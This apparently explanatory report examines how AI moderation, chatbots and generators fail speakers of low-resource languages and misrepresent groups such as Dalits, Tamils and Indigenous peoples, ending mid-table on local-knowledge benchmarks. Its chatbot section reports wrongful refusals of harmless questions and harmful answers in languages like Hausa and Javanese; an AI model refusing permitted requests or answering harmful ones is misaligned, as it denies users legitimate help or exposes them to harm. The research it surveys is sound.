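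Suppose a classifier scores posts for abuse in two languages, with five harmless and five abusive posts in each. In language A, which was common in its training data, the harmless posts score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the abusive ones 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Language B was rare in the training data. The classifier mistakes some of B's ordinary words for insults, so the harmless posts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. It also fails to detect B's slurs, so the abusive posts score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

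| Threshold | A: harmless removed | A: abusive left up | B: harmless removed | B: abusive left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier makes no mistakes in language A, but in language B its false positive rate is 40% and its false negative rate is 60%. Moving the threshold for B only lowers one error rate by raising the other. To reduce both, the developer needs examples labelled by people who know the language.

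A classifier with a low false positive rate can still wrongly remove many posts, because most posts are harmless. If 100 of 100,000 posts are abusive, a classifier that catches all of them but also removes 1% of the rest will remove 999 harmless posts, so about nine in ten of its removals will be mistakes.

*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), which compares CDT's studies of four languages, found that companies disclose little about how they moderate content. Most of the evidence therefore comes from individual cases, surveys and interviews.

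### Harmless posts removed

In 1981 a fire destroyed about 97,000 volumes in the Jaffna Library in Sri Lanka, and Tamils have since built online archives to preserve what is left of their history. Much of this material mentions the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), an armed group that fought the Sri Lankan state until its defeat in 2009. Some governments and platforms classify the LTTE as a terrorist organisation.

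People told Bhatia and Elswah that platforms had removed newspaper clippings from the 1980s, and photographs of shopfronts with the name Prabhakaran, a common Tamil name that the LTTE's leader also had. Another removed picture showed a friend holding gloriosa lilies, a flower that Tamil nationalists use as a symbol, with the words "We remember and resist".

These removals probably had more than one cause. Classifying the LTTE as terrorist was a policy decision, and a rule broad enough to cover historical clippings would remove them however well the software processed Tamil. Mistaking a shop sign for a tribute to a dead commander looks more like a recognition error, which better Tamil training data might prevent. Better data would not prevent removals requested by the Sri Lankan government, which frequently asks platforms to take down posts, according to press reports that Bhatia and Elswah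 cite. Nobody told the users whether the government had made such a request here.

The same distinction applies to *shaheed*, the Arabic word for martyr. If a platform bans the word outright, a classifier that removes a post using it for an ordinary death has applied the rule correctly, and the rule is at fault. If the rules allow that use, the classifier or its annotators are at fault.

Platforms can also hide a post without removing it. In *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), a Moroccan content creator said that Instagram stories mentioning Palestine drew barely 1,000 viewers, compared with the usual 20,000. The drop might have come from a misreading, a deliberate choice by the platform or a lack of interest among followers. Platforms can deliberately limit a post's reach even when their software interprets it correctly. A TikTok moderator described a label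 that keeps a video out of search results, and Instagram's owner, Meta, had announced that the app would stop proactively recommending political content.

### Abuse and incitement left up

Tamil users said that platforms ignored caste-based harassment while acting on similar attacks that were not about caste. Elswah and colleagues attribute this to policies written in the United States that did not list caste as a protected characteristic. A classifier trained to enforce such a policy would leave caste abuse online even if it could detect every slur.

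Policy changes alone do not solve the problem. *Online Caste Hate Speech* (Kain, Narayan and colleagues, 2021) found that several platforms had revised their rules, but that many forms for reporting abuse still listed gender and race and left out caste. In a report covered by The News Minute in *Bluesky needs better content moderation to tackle casteism, Islamophobia*, the anti-caste organisation Equality Labs asked Bluesky, a newer platform, to make caste a protected category.

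Vocabulary is easier to supply. Tattle, an Indian group, publishes a free list of more than 600 slurs in Indian languages, including Tamil, and keeps adding misspellings and mixed-language forms. A platform that used it as a blocklist would repeat the mistake developers made with C4, and would also remove victims' screenshots along with the abuse. It would be safer to send posts containing listed words to reviewers who know the language.

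Former moderators of content in Quechua, a group of Indigenous languages with about 10 million speakers in the Andes, described rules that had been translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some of the offensive terms in the rules meant nothing in Quechua, while harmful Quechua expressions with no Spanish equivalent stayed online because no rule mentioned them. One major company had hired Indigenous-language moderators only a few years earlier. A representative of a social media company said the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish before reviewing them. This surprised language technology researchers, who did not think the software was ready.

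The gravest case is Myanmar, where in 2017 the security forces killed, tortured and raped Rohingya people, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove many thousands from their homes. Amnesty International, quoted in *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*, concluded that Facebook's algorithms had intensified hatred of the Rohingya in the preceding months and years, and that this contributed to the violence. Amnesty's criticism covers the promotion of hateful posts as well as the failure to detect them. Ranking posts by how much attention they attract is a design fault, because it can spread incitement without any model assessing what the posts mean. The number of employees who could read the posts was a staffing decision. According to the article, people had warned Facebook at least fifteen times, so a shortage of training data cannot be the main excuse.

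### What the four language studies found

CDT studied Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Between March 2024 and April 2025 its researchers surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries and interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff, creators and activists. They also held roundtables with 39 language technology experts and focus groups with 25 users in the Maghreb.

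| Language | Worried about hate speech | Worried about removal of content | Had content removed or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 82% | 78% | 58% |
| Quechua | 77% | 69% | 42% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 77% | 62% | 41% |
| Kiswahili | 76% | 50% | 22% |

In every group, at least three-quarters worried about hate speech and about half or more worried about removals, so these users do not simply want more or less moderation. *Does AI Understand Arabic?* (Elswah, 2024) describes the same inconsistency in Facebook's treatment of Arabic.

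The last column does not measure error rates. Some of the removed posts will have broken reasonable rules, and people who post more have more posts that could be removed. CDT's local partners, several of them digital rights groups, also distributed the survey, so it may have reached unusually political users. That could explain part of the difference between Tamil and Kiswahili.

Users' explanations are also weak evidence of causes. Of the 83 Tamil respondents whose content a platform had restricted, 55 thought the platform wanted to silence their opinion, and only one thought it did not understand the language. The respondents could not see who or what had made the decision.

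The interviews with moderators help explain how errors arise. Moderators, most of whom work for outsourcing firms, had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, or one every 25 to 36 seconds in an eight-hour shift with an hour's break. Training lasted about two weeks and relied on Western examples, such as the pages of American celebrities.

Companies also sent posts to people who spoke the wrong variety of a language. Tunisian moderators reviewed posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans handled most Kiswahili content, including posts from Tanzania, because outsourcing firms hired locally to avoid dealing with visas. Even neighbouring countries can use the same word differently. Elswah gives the example of *qar'a*, which means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Some American companies machine-translated Tamil posts into English without telling reviewers the original language, and gave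 their Tamil-speaking moderators posts in other languages. As a result, a Tamil post might never reach the moderators who would have understood it.

Moderators' mistakes can affect more than the original post, because companies use moderators' decisions to train automated systems. When a Tunisian moderator guesses what a post in a Gulf dialect means, the software learns from that guess as if it were a correct label.

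### One set of rules or many

Most large American platforms apply the same rules everywhere. Company staff told Elswah and colleagues that this lets them apply their policies to millions or even billions of posts a year, treats users equally, and gives authoritarian governments less room to demand changes. Moderators also found a single set of rules easier to learn. Elswah and colleagues leave open whether uniform rules actually prevent government interference.

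TikTok adapts some rules to each region. Its moderators said they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow it from Tunisia. Kenyan users could post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, while Tanzanian users could not. These rules follow local norms, but those may be the norms of the people with the most power. A platform that follows them closely can end up suppressing posts about women's rights or sexual minorities.

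JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to posts from their own country and relies less on automation. Elswah and colleagues consider this approach promising. However, JamiiForums has three million users, so its example does not show whether the method would work at Facebook's scale.

CDT recommends that companies explain each removal, say whether software made the decision and whether that software was trained on the language in question, and offer an appeal. It wants companies to hire moderators from across a language's dialects, give them better pay and psychological support, and judge them by accuracy more than speed. It also recommends training automated tools on text written by native speakers, testing them separately in each region, and giving users a say in the rules, including a way to challenge local norms that violate their rights. These proposals follow sensibly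 from the interviews, but CDT did not test whether any of them reduces errors.

### Chatbots make both errors too

A chatbot can refuse a harmless question or answer one that its developer wanted it to refuse. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) argues that speakers of low-resource languages get more of both errors. In a 2024 test it cites, GPT-4 gave harmful answers much more often in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese than in English. GPT-4 also followed instructions about 80% of the time in low-resource languages, compared with almost always in English. The paper has less data on wrongful refusals, but it warns that a model may mistake an ordinary question about Muslim religious practice for extremism.

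In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) summarise their own 2025 studies, mostly of models that anyone can download. These models gave more unsafe answers in low-resource languages and to messages that mix languages, as many people's everyday messages do. When researchers used English to correct a fact in a model, the correction often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada.

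Neither paper tested the leading models of late 2026. Their safety behaviour may have improved along with their grasp of idioms, but the evidence here is too old to show by how much.

One reason for the uncertainty is that few researchers test low-resource languages. Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 safety studies and found only 18 that did so meaningfully. They searched only for publications in English and conclude that the true share is probably even lower. It could equally be higher, since a study of safety in Javanese might well be published in Indonesian. Test sets also favour English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) cites a review in which every public safety dataset included English, and only two were bilingual, in English and Chinese.

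Researchers disagree about how late in training a developer can fix the problem. Lucas and colleagues report that reward models picked the better answer only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages, no better than chance. They conclude that post-training alone cannot close the gap and that developers have to address safety during pretraining. But Banerjee and colleagues made models safer in all ten languages they tested by adjusting about 3% of a trained model's parameters. This suggests that late corrections can work if they target each language, though it does not show that ordinary post-training works.

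### Harms that the categories leave out

A translated safety test still covers only the harms in the original. A Tamil version of an American test, for example, checks whether a model recognises American harms in Tamil, but has no questions about caste unless the original did. Lucas and colleagues list caste slurs in South Asia, ethnic targeting in East Africa and sectarian incitement in the Middle East as harms that systems trained on English often miss. Banerjee and colleagues examined models across 11 cultures and found that some with acceptable toxicity scores still gave answers that local annotators judged insensitive or harmful.

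Whether a chatbot's answer is safe depends on the user's situation as well as their culture. For *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai wrote guardrail policies in English and Farsi for a chatbot that answers asylum seekers' questions. The policies require answers to account for dangers such as detention and hostile governments. Advice to contact the authorities would pass most general safety tests, but it could endanger someone they want to detain.

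Rest of World, which covers technology outside the West, brought the subject to a wider audience in 2026 with Chandran's *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere*. The article's most striking examples concern Tigrinya, the language of about 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation had translated smallpox as syphilis, gonorrhoea as diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides.

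In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic. Half came from public health information and half from an American hospital's discharge notes. Native speakers rated the translations, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked the ratings. Google Translate consistently translated "antibiotic" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya. In Amharic, it turned a plan to "wean down" a medicine into a plan to cut off breasts.

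The translation model made these errors, probably because of a shortage of medical text in both languages. The researchers deliberately included sentences that were garbled when translated back into English, so the study cannot show how often an ordinary patient would meet such an error. It also tested a translation service, whereas Chandran writes about the safety of AI in general.

Several publications repeat the insecticide example. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) attributes it to a preliminary report by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* (Jordan News, 2026) repeats it from Rest of World, with "pesticides" in place of "insecticides". These accounts probably all come from the same experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

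Orembo, of the think tank Research ICT Africa, also makes the central argument in Chandran's article. She separates model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, such as discrimination, language failures and decisions that nobody can appeal. AI safety institutes concentrate on model risks, so a model can pass their tests and still do harm in a country where nobody tested it. She proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union to pool scarce expertise. Her two categories overlap in the Tigrinya case, where the model made the error but the danger depends on whether the hospital has an interpreter.

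### What companies have said and changed

Automated moderation is difficult and expensive to build for languages with little training data, as companies told CDT, but researchers at the roundtables had already built datasets and tools for these languages that companies seldom used. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts working on the same four languages for *Think Outside the Data* and also found causes beyond the shortage of data.

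Meta says its regional teams compile lists of slurs for each market. By May 2025 it had also changed its policy on hateful conduct and planned to rely more on users' reports and less on automatic detection. This should reduce wrongful removals by software, but it leaves more of the reporting to the people under attack. Among Tamil respondents who had reported a post, about 63% said reporting did not help and the content stayed up. Organised groups can also abuse reports to silence people.

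The research lab of Cohere, a chatbot developer, has acknowledged the gap. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), the lab asks policymakers to support datasets in more languages, greater transparency and further research. Lucas and colleagues want developers to track, for every language, both how well a model resists harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. If developers tracked only the first measure, they could make a chatbot look safer in Hausa by having it refuse more requests of all kinds.

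## How generated text and images stereotype or omit groups

A chatbot can interpret a message correctly and still misrepresent the people it writes about. Stereotyping attaches a false or demeaning trait to a group, as when a model gives a sewage worker a Dalit surname. Flattening presents only one version of a varied group, as when a model has every non-binary person complain that others ignore their pronouns. Erasure is an omission that repeats an existing injustice, as when a model deletes the word "Dalit" while polishing a Dalit researcher's email.

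These distortions overlap, since a stereotype also hides group members who don't fit it, but they require different evidence. One sentence can be enough to show a stereotype, but flattening appears only across many outputs. Erasure is the hardest to establish because every text leaves something out.

### When an omission counts as erasure

In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and found that most never specified what a better output would look like. Their six-part definition describes erasure as the *de-emphasis* of a *target* in an *object of analysis* that should reflect some *base knowledge*, compared with an *alternative* that does less to reproduce certain *background conditions*.

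*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, describes a test email that began "My name is Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher". When asked to polish it, Google's Gemini kept the surname but dropped "Dalit".

| Part | Question | Answer for Kamble's email |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what does the output play down? | His identity as a Dalit |
| Object of analysis | Where does this happen? | Gemini's rewritten email |
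| Background conditions | Which injustice might the output repeat? | A long history of leaving Dalits unnamed for the sake of neutrality |
| Base knowledge | What should the output reflect? | The original email |
| Alternative | What would be better? | A polished email that still says "Dalit researcher" |
| De-emphasis | How do the two differ? | The word is missing |

If the original had called Kamble only "a researcher", the same rewrite from Gemini would not have erased anything, because the original would not have mentioned his caste. Guessing his caste from his surname would have been worse, since he might have wanted to keep it private.

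A gap in the training data may excuse the developer of a summariser but not the developer of a chatbot, because base knowledge means what people expect the output to reflect. For a summary, that is the source text. But Liu and colleagues point out that people may expect a general question-answering system to cover traditions recorded in many languages, even if its developer trained it only on English.

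The target can also be different from the group that suffers. In the paper's main example, a summary of a news article says that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting", not that police officers shot and killed him. The summary plays down what the officers did, but it harms the people affected by police violence.

### Caste in generated stories

For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, to write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half of the prompts asked for the main characters' caste. The researchers sorted the castes in those stories into official categories and compared the results with the 2011 census. The table shows the share of stories about the General castes, the official category for people outside the groups that qualify for affirmative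 action. Each figure is based on 100 stories.

| State | General castes in the population | Birth stories | Wedding stories | Death stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 27% | 70% | 78% | 78% |
| Odisha | 15% | 50% | 51% | 39% |
| Tamil Nadu | 5% | 52% | 54% | 28% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 20% | 76% | 84% | 77% |

The Scheduled Castes, the category that includes Dalits, make up about a fifth of Uttar Pradesh's population but appeared in only 4% of the birth stories generated for the state.

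Asking for variety had erratic effects. When the model was shown its earlier birth stories from Rajasthan and asked for "another", the General castes' share fell from 70% to 16%, well below their share of the population. In Uttar Pradesh it fell only from 76% to 73%. In Odisha, asking for "a different" death story raised the share about Scheduled Tribes from 16% to 70%, although they are 22% of the population. These more varied stories often called the characters "tribal" without naming a tribe, so they included Scheduled Tribes more often but obscured the differences between them. The model also invented 18% of the caste names in its Odisha stories.

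The wedding stories also greatly overstated how common marriages between caste categories are, perhaps because the model assigned each partner's caste separately. If it did so in proportion to the population, the expected share of mixed couples would be the sum of p(1 − p) over the categories, where p is each category's share. In Uttar Pradesh, leaving out the Scheduled Tribes, the shares are about 22%, 56% and 22%, which gives 59%, compared with an actual rate of about 9%. When the prompt asked for variety, the stories often showed couples overcoming social barriers, but the number of mixed couples still understates how strongly caste restricts whom people marry.

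There is less evidence on later models. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) found that DeepSeek V3 favoured dominant castes such as Brahmin and Bania when completing sentences, and underrepresented Valmiki and Chamar, two Dalit communities. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate reports that ChatGPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit". The Center's own 2026 audit found that Grok, Gemini and Claude all gave "the most intelligent engineer in the office" a surname associated with dominant castes.

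The audit also prompted the models to name a person doing manual scavenging, the removal of human waste by hand, which India has outlawed. Grok gave "Ramesh Valmiki", whose surname is tied to communities forced into this work. Claude gave "Ramesh Kumar" and Gemini "Kabir Verma". The Center criticises these answers too, because no answer included the fact that the work is illegal and linked to caste. A Dalit name repeats the stereotype and a neutral one hides who is made to do the work, so a model can avoid both problems only by adding an explanation that the prompt didn't request.

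Claude kept the word "Dalit" in one professional biography and deleted it from another, while Grok usually kept it. The Center does not report the model versions or how many times it ran each prompt, so the audit shows that current chatbots can delete references to caste, but not how often they do.

### Places reduced to one theme

In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) use "erasure" more broadly than Liu and colleagues, to cover both omission and simplification, which is close to flattening. To measure simplification, they had a language model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and three crowdworkers checked each description for themes such as culture and the economy.

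Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture most often were in the West, and nine of the ten whose descriptions mentioned it least often were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned the economy most often were also in Africa or Asia. Even so, descriptions of African cities mentioned culture (21.4%) slightly more often than the economy (20.0%), so the model did not reduce these cities to their economies.

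Qadri and colleagues measured omission by asking a model for travel advice with prompts such as "I like museums. Which city should I visit?" They collected 280 answers across seven interests. Southern European cities appeared in 49% of the answers and Western European ones in 41%. Eight regions never appeared, including Western, Eastern and Central Africa, the Caribbean and Central Asia. Northern Europe did well, but London was the only city the model suggested there. Southern Asia came up mainly for people interested in spirituality.

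Eight of the 22 regions appeared in none of the 280 answers, and lack of space does not explain this. Each answer named cities in only two or three regions on average, so any one answer had to omit most regions. But if a region had even a 2% chance of appearing in each answer, the probability of it being missing from all 280 would be about 0.3% (0.98^280).

It is less clear how often each region should appear. Paris may suit a person who likes museums, and recommending every region equally often would be an odd goal for a travel adviser. Liu and colleagues note that the study describes the history of Western portrayals in detail but only implies what a better alternative would be. Seth and colleagues' stories raise the same question, because matching the census is only one possible standard for fiction.

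### Speaking as a member of a group

Some companies sell simulated survey participants, which are language models that answer as if they belonged to a particular group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests how well this works by comparing models with 3,200 people in the United States. Some of these people answered questions as members of their own group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, answered the same questions as if they belonged to each group. The researchers then measured whether the models' answers were more like those of the group's members or those of the imitators.

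They used six measures of similarity on four models, which gave 24 comparisons for a question about what life is like for the group in America. Two political questions per group gave another 48. The table counts the comparisons in which the model's answers were significantly closer to those of the outsiders.

| Group | Life in America (of 24) | Politics (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 23 | 15 |
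| People with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary people | 16 | 32 |

The pattern did not hold for every group, and it was absent when the models judged whether messages were toxic. In one example of the pattern, GPT-4, writing as a person with impaired vision, began its opinion on immigration by explaining that it couldn't fully see pictures of crowds at the border. Blind people can learn about immigration in the same ways as anyone who listens to the news, though a sighted person might imagine that blindness affects political views like this.

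Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how identity appears in training data. People seldom state their identity when they write, so phrases such as "a blind person" often come from someone else describing the group. Names, however, often appear next to their owners' words. When the researchers replaced "Black man" or "Black woman" in prompts with names common in those groups, the models' answers often moved closer to what Black participants had written, which supports this explanation. Using names helped less for white men and women.

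Flattening, where the models' answers were less varied than people's, was more widespread than imitation of outsiders. It occurred for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. On being non-binary, the models repeatedly described the difficulty of others ignoring one's pronouns. Among the human participants, one used both "he" and "they", and another described misconceptions about who "qualifies" as non-binary. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, turned GPT-4's answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's.

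Generated text can also omit sexual minorities. All the couples in Seth and colleagues' 2,400 wedding stories were heterosexual. India does not legally recognise same-sex marriage, but the prompts asked for fiction, and some same-sex couples there hold weddings anyway. Liu and colleagues warn that language models could erase bisexuality by adding false information, as newspapers have done. In 2013 the British diver Tom Daley said that he was dating a man and still fancied girls, but most newspapers called him gay.

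*Disability Across Cultures* (2025) compared how disabled people in India and eight language models rated comments for ableism, which is prejudice against disabled people. The four Western models rated the comments as more ableist than the participants did, and the four models built for Indian languages rated them as less ableist. Some of the Indian models' written explanations dismissed invisible or intellectual disabilities altogether. Building a model for a country's languages therefore doesn't ensure that it reflects the views of that country's disabled people. The study tested only how models judge harm, so it can't show how they would portray a disabled character.

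### What audits of image generators count

Most audits of image generators use software to label the people in thousands of pictures. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of these audits, finds that they concentrate on gender and on race or skin tone. Many audits treat equal shares as fair, for example between men and women or across six skin tones, without justifying that target. Others compare the pictures with employment statistics. If 30% of a country's judges were women, a generator that showed women as 30% of judges would match the employment statistics but fail an audit that expects equal shares.

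Audits that count gender and skin tone reveal little about how image generators depict Indigenous peoples. A generator could put every Māori or Navajo person in ceremonial dress, or combine the clothing of several nations, without changing those counts. The labelling software may also miss these errors, because audits often use CLIP, whose training data may include few accurate captions for a woomera or a particular nation's regalia.

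Audits of newer generators still focus on race. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared three models, including Google's Imagen-4 Fast and Flux Schnell from the German company Black Forest Labs. The researchers wanted to test the auditing method and chose fast, cheap versions over the companies' best ones, so the study does not assess current image generators as a whole.

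### How writing suggestions changed Indian writers' English

A model can also change how people describe their own culture. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept or ignore.

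The model's first suggestion for food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. For Indian participants, all but one of its first suggestions for a public figure were Western. The model switched to Indian suggestions once a writer typed enough Indian context. On average, 53% of the text in essays Indians wrote with AI assistance came from the model, compared with 42% for Americans.

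Indian and American essays became more alike with suggestions, and their average cosine similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A classifier trained to tell the two groups apart was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which contained few cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above guessing. Better grammar doesn't explain the change, since errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

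The content changed too. One unassisted essay on Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and honouring cows. An assisted one mentioned lamps and fireworks but relied on phrases about family gatherings, happiness and warmth that would suit almost any festival. By Liu and colleagues' definition, the assisted essay is closer to flattening than erasure, unless there is evidence that the writer would otherwise have included the missing details.

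There is less evidence that the Indian essays became specifically American. Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted essays from each country with unassisted ones from the other. The Indian essays moved towards unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and the American essays moved towards unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. Both shifts are small. Indian participants also used more of the model's text, so their essays would probably have changed more even if the suggestions had been culturally neutral. The significance tests treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

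The effect on what people chose to write about is also uncertain. Three assisted Indian participants named sushi as their favourite food, and no unassisted ones did. In essays about public figures, 44% of the assisted ones and 54% of the unassisted ones featured Indian figures. The two groups had 36 and 24 writers, so chance could explain either difference.

### Training data or post-training

Hofmann and colleagues' dialect experiments showed that stereotypes can come from pretraining alone. Wang and colleagues' experiment with names also suggests that pretraining is a source, because the names changed the models' answers as one would expect if the models had learned about some groups mainly from outsiders.

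The cause of flattening is harder to trace. Wang and colleagues blame the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the likeliest answer, but pretraining also penalises a model for exaggerating how common that answer is. If 60% of a group answer a question one way and 40% another, and a model gives the first answer a probability of q, the average penalty in training is −0.6 ln(q) − 0.4 ln(1 − q). This is lowest, at 0.67, when q is 0.6, and rises to 0.98 when q is 0.9, so a perfectly trained model would reproduce the 60:40 split. Real models are imperfect and may not learn which answers are common in a small group, but a consistent exaggeration of the majority suggests that something else contributes.

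Post-training is a likely cause. In the standard theory, training with a reward model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. If 80% of annotators prefer the first, it scores about 1.4 points higher, and with β at 0.5 its share rises to 96%. A modest preference among annotators can therefore nearly eliminate an answer that 40% of the group would give.

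Seth and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from stories generated by GPT-4 Turbo. Muslims are 14% of India's population, and there is plenty of text by and about them online, yet the stories were overwhelmingly Hindu. The researchers describe this as a "winner-takes-all" effect that more diverse training data might not correct. Their inference is reasonable, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare the stories with the training data, because the company has not published it. The effect was weaker for caste. In Tamil Nadu, 46% of the birth stories were about the Other Backward Classes, the official category for disadvantaged castes in the middle of the hierarchy.

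Wang and colleagues' results fit both explanations. The two GPT models, which had extensive post-training, gave especially uniform answers. But a version of Llama whose developers had removed moralising answers from its later training data also gave less varied answers than people did. That model still learned from another model's answers, so it may have inherited their uniformity.

Models had learned *taarof* but didn't apply it in English, and GPT-4o's writing suggestions follow the same pattern. GPT-4o could suggest Indian foods and festivals, but it defaulted to Western suggestions. More Indian training text might change that default, as might different post-training or a prompt that included the writer's country.

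The most direct test would be to give the same prompts to a model before and after post-training. Tracing an output to particular pages is much harder. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, explain that examples seen late in training have more influence than earlier ones. Retraining a model on reshuffled data therefore doesn't show what one finished model learned from a given page.

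### When a correction causes new errors

Companies often correct a model's output without changing what it has learned. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 showed mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Biderman and colleagues argue that this made the pictures look more diverse but left the model's bias in place. They compare it with Google's response after Google Photos labelled Black users as apes. Google eventually stopped the software from recognising primates, and more than a decade later it still couldn't identify a gorilla.

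Varying the race and gender of the people shown works fairly well for a prompt like "a CEO", which specifies neither, but it fails when the prompt describes a historical group whose makeup is known. In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for German soldiers of 1943 received pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google paused the chatbot's generation of images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

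The error therefore came from a decision about how the system should behave, and more pictures of German soldiers in the training data might not have prevented it. The images were factually wrong, and by showing a racist state's army as racially mixed, they also played down the exclusion on which that state was built. This can meet Liu and colleagues' definition of erasure, even though Google had meant to include more people.

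## What tests of local knowledge show about current models

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. To test models in other languages, they often just translate an English benchmark. A common choice is MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 that covers 57 subjects, including US history and law. A model that correctly answers a question about US law in Chichewa can evidently read Chichewa and knows some US law, but it may know nothing about Malawi.

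Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, measured how common such questions are. They drew 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had at least three annotators judge whether each one required knowledge of a particular culture, place or English dialect. They found that 28% did, though the share in the full test may differ because the sample gave every subject equal weight. Of the annotators' cultural labels, 86.5% were Western, 4% South Asian, 1.1% African and 0.7% Indigenous. North America and Europe made up 84.9% of the regional labels. Even the ethics questions use "moral standards in the US" as the basis for judgement.

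The other 72% are still useful in translation. An anatomy question has the same answer everywhere, so if a model gets it right in English and wrong in Yoruba, language is the likely cause. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two groups of questions separately. When they ranked 14 models on the culturally sensitive questions alone, there were 5.7 rank changes on average from the overall ranking, compared with 3.4 for the neutral questions. Some of that difference is expected, because the neutral questions make up most of the sample and scores on the smaller, culturally sensitive group are noisier.

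To find out what a model knows about Malawi, researchers need tests that people wrote locally.

### Four kinds of knowledge in local exams

The broadest such test is *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, November 2026), which has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. The questions come from school and university exams, professional qualifications and licensing tests, such as driving tests. The first version, *INCLUDE*, covered 44 languages. The new one covers 32 African languages, including Nyanja, although its 997 Nyanja questions come from Mozambique, not Malawi. About 78% of the questions are new, so models are less likely to have memorised them from earlier benchmarks.

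Romanou and colleagues sort the questions into four types. The questions in this table are illustrations, not items from the test.

| Type | Illustrative question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | What is 15% of 80? | Nothing local |
| Region-conditional | At what age can people vote? | The country's rules |
| Region-anchored | What is the capital of Malawi? | A local fact that is easy to find in English |
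| Region-embedded | What does a pregnant Malawian woman mean by "I have thrown away water"? | Knowledge recorded mainly within one community |

Region-conditional questions also include disputed history. EPFL's *Beyond translation* (2025), an article from the Swiss university behind the test, uses Alexander the Great's burning of Persepolis in 330 BCE as an example. A Persian account might explain the fire as contempt for Persian culture, and a Greek one as revenge for Xerxes' invasion of Greece. The language of a question doesn't always determine which rules or account apply. The test's Spanish questions, for instance, come from 20 countries.

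Each question in the last two types has one fixed answer about a particular place. The types differ in whether major English-language reference works reliably contain the answer. If local knowledge is scarce in training data, models should do worse on the region-embedded questions.

### How far accuracy falls

All the models did worse on them. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in the original language, with every language weighted equally. Random guessing would score 25%.

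| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-conditional | Region-anchored | Region-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
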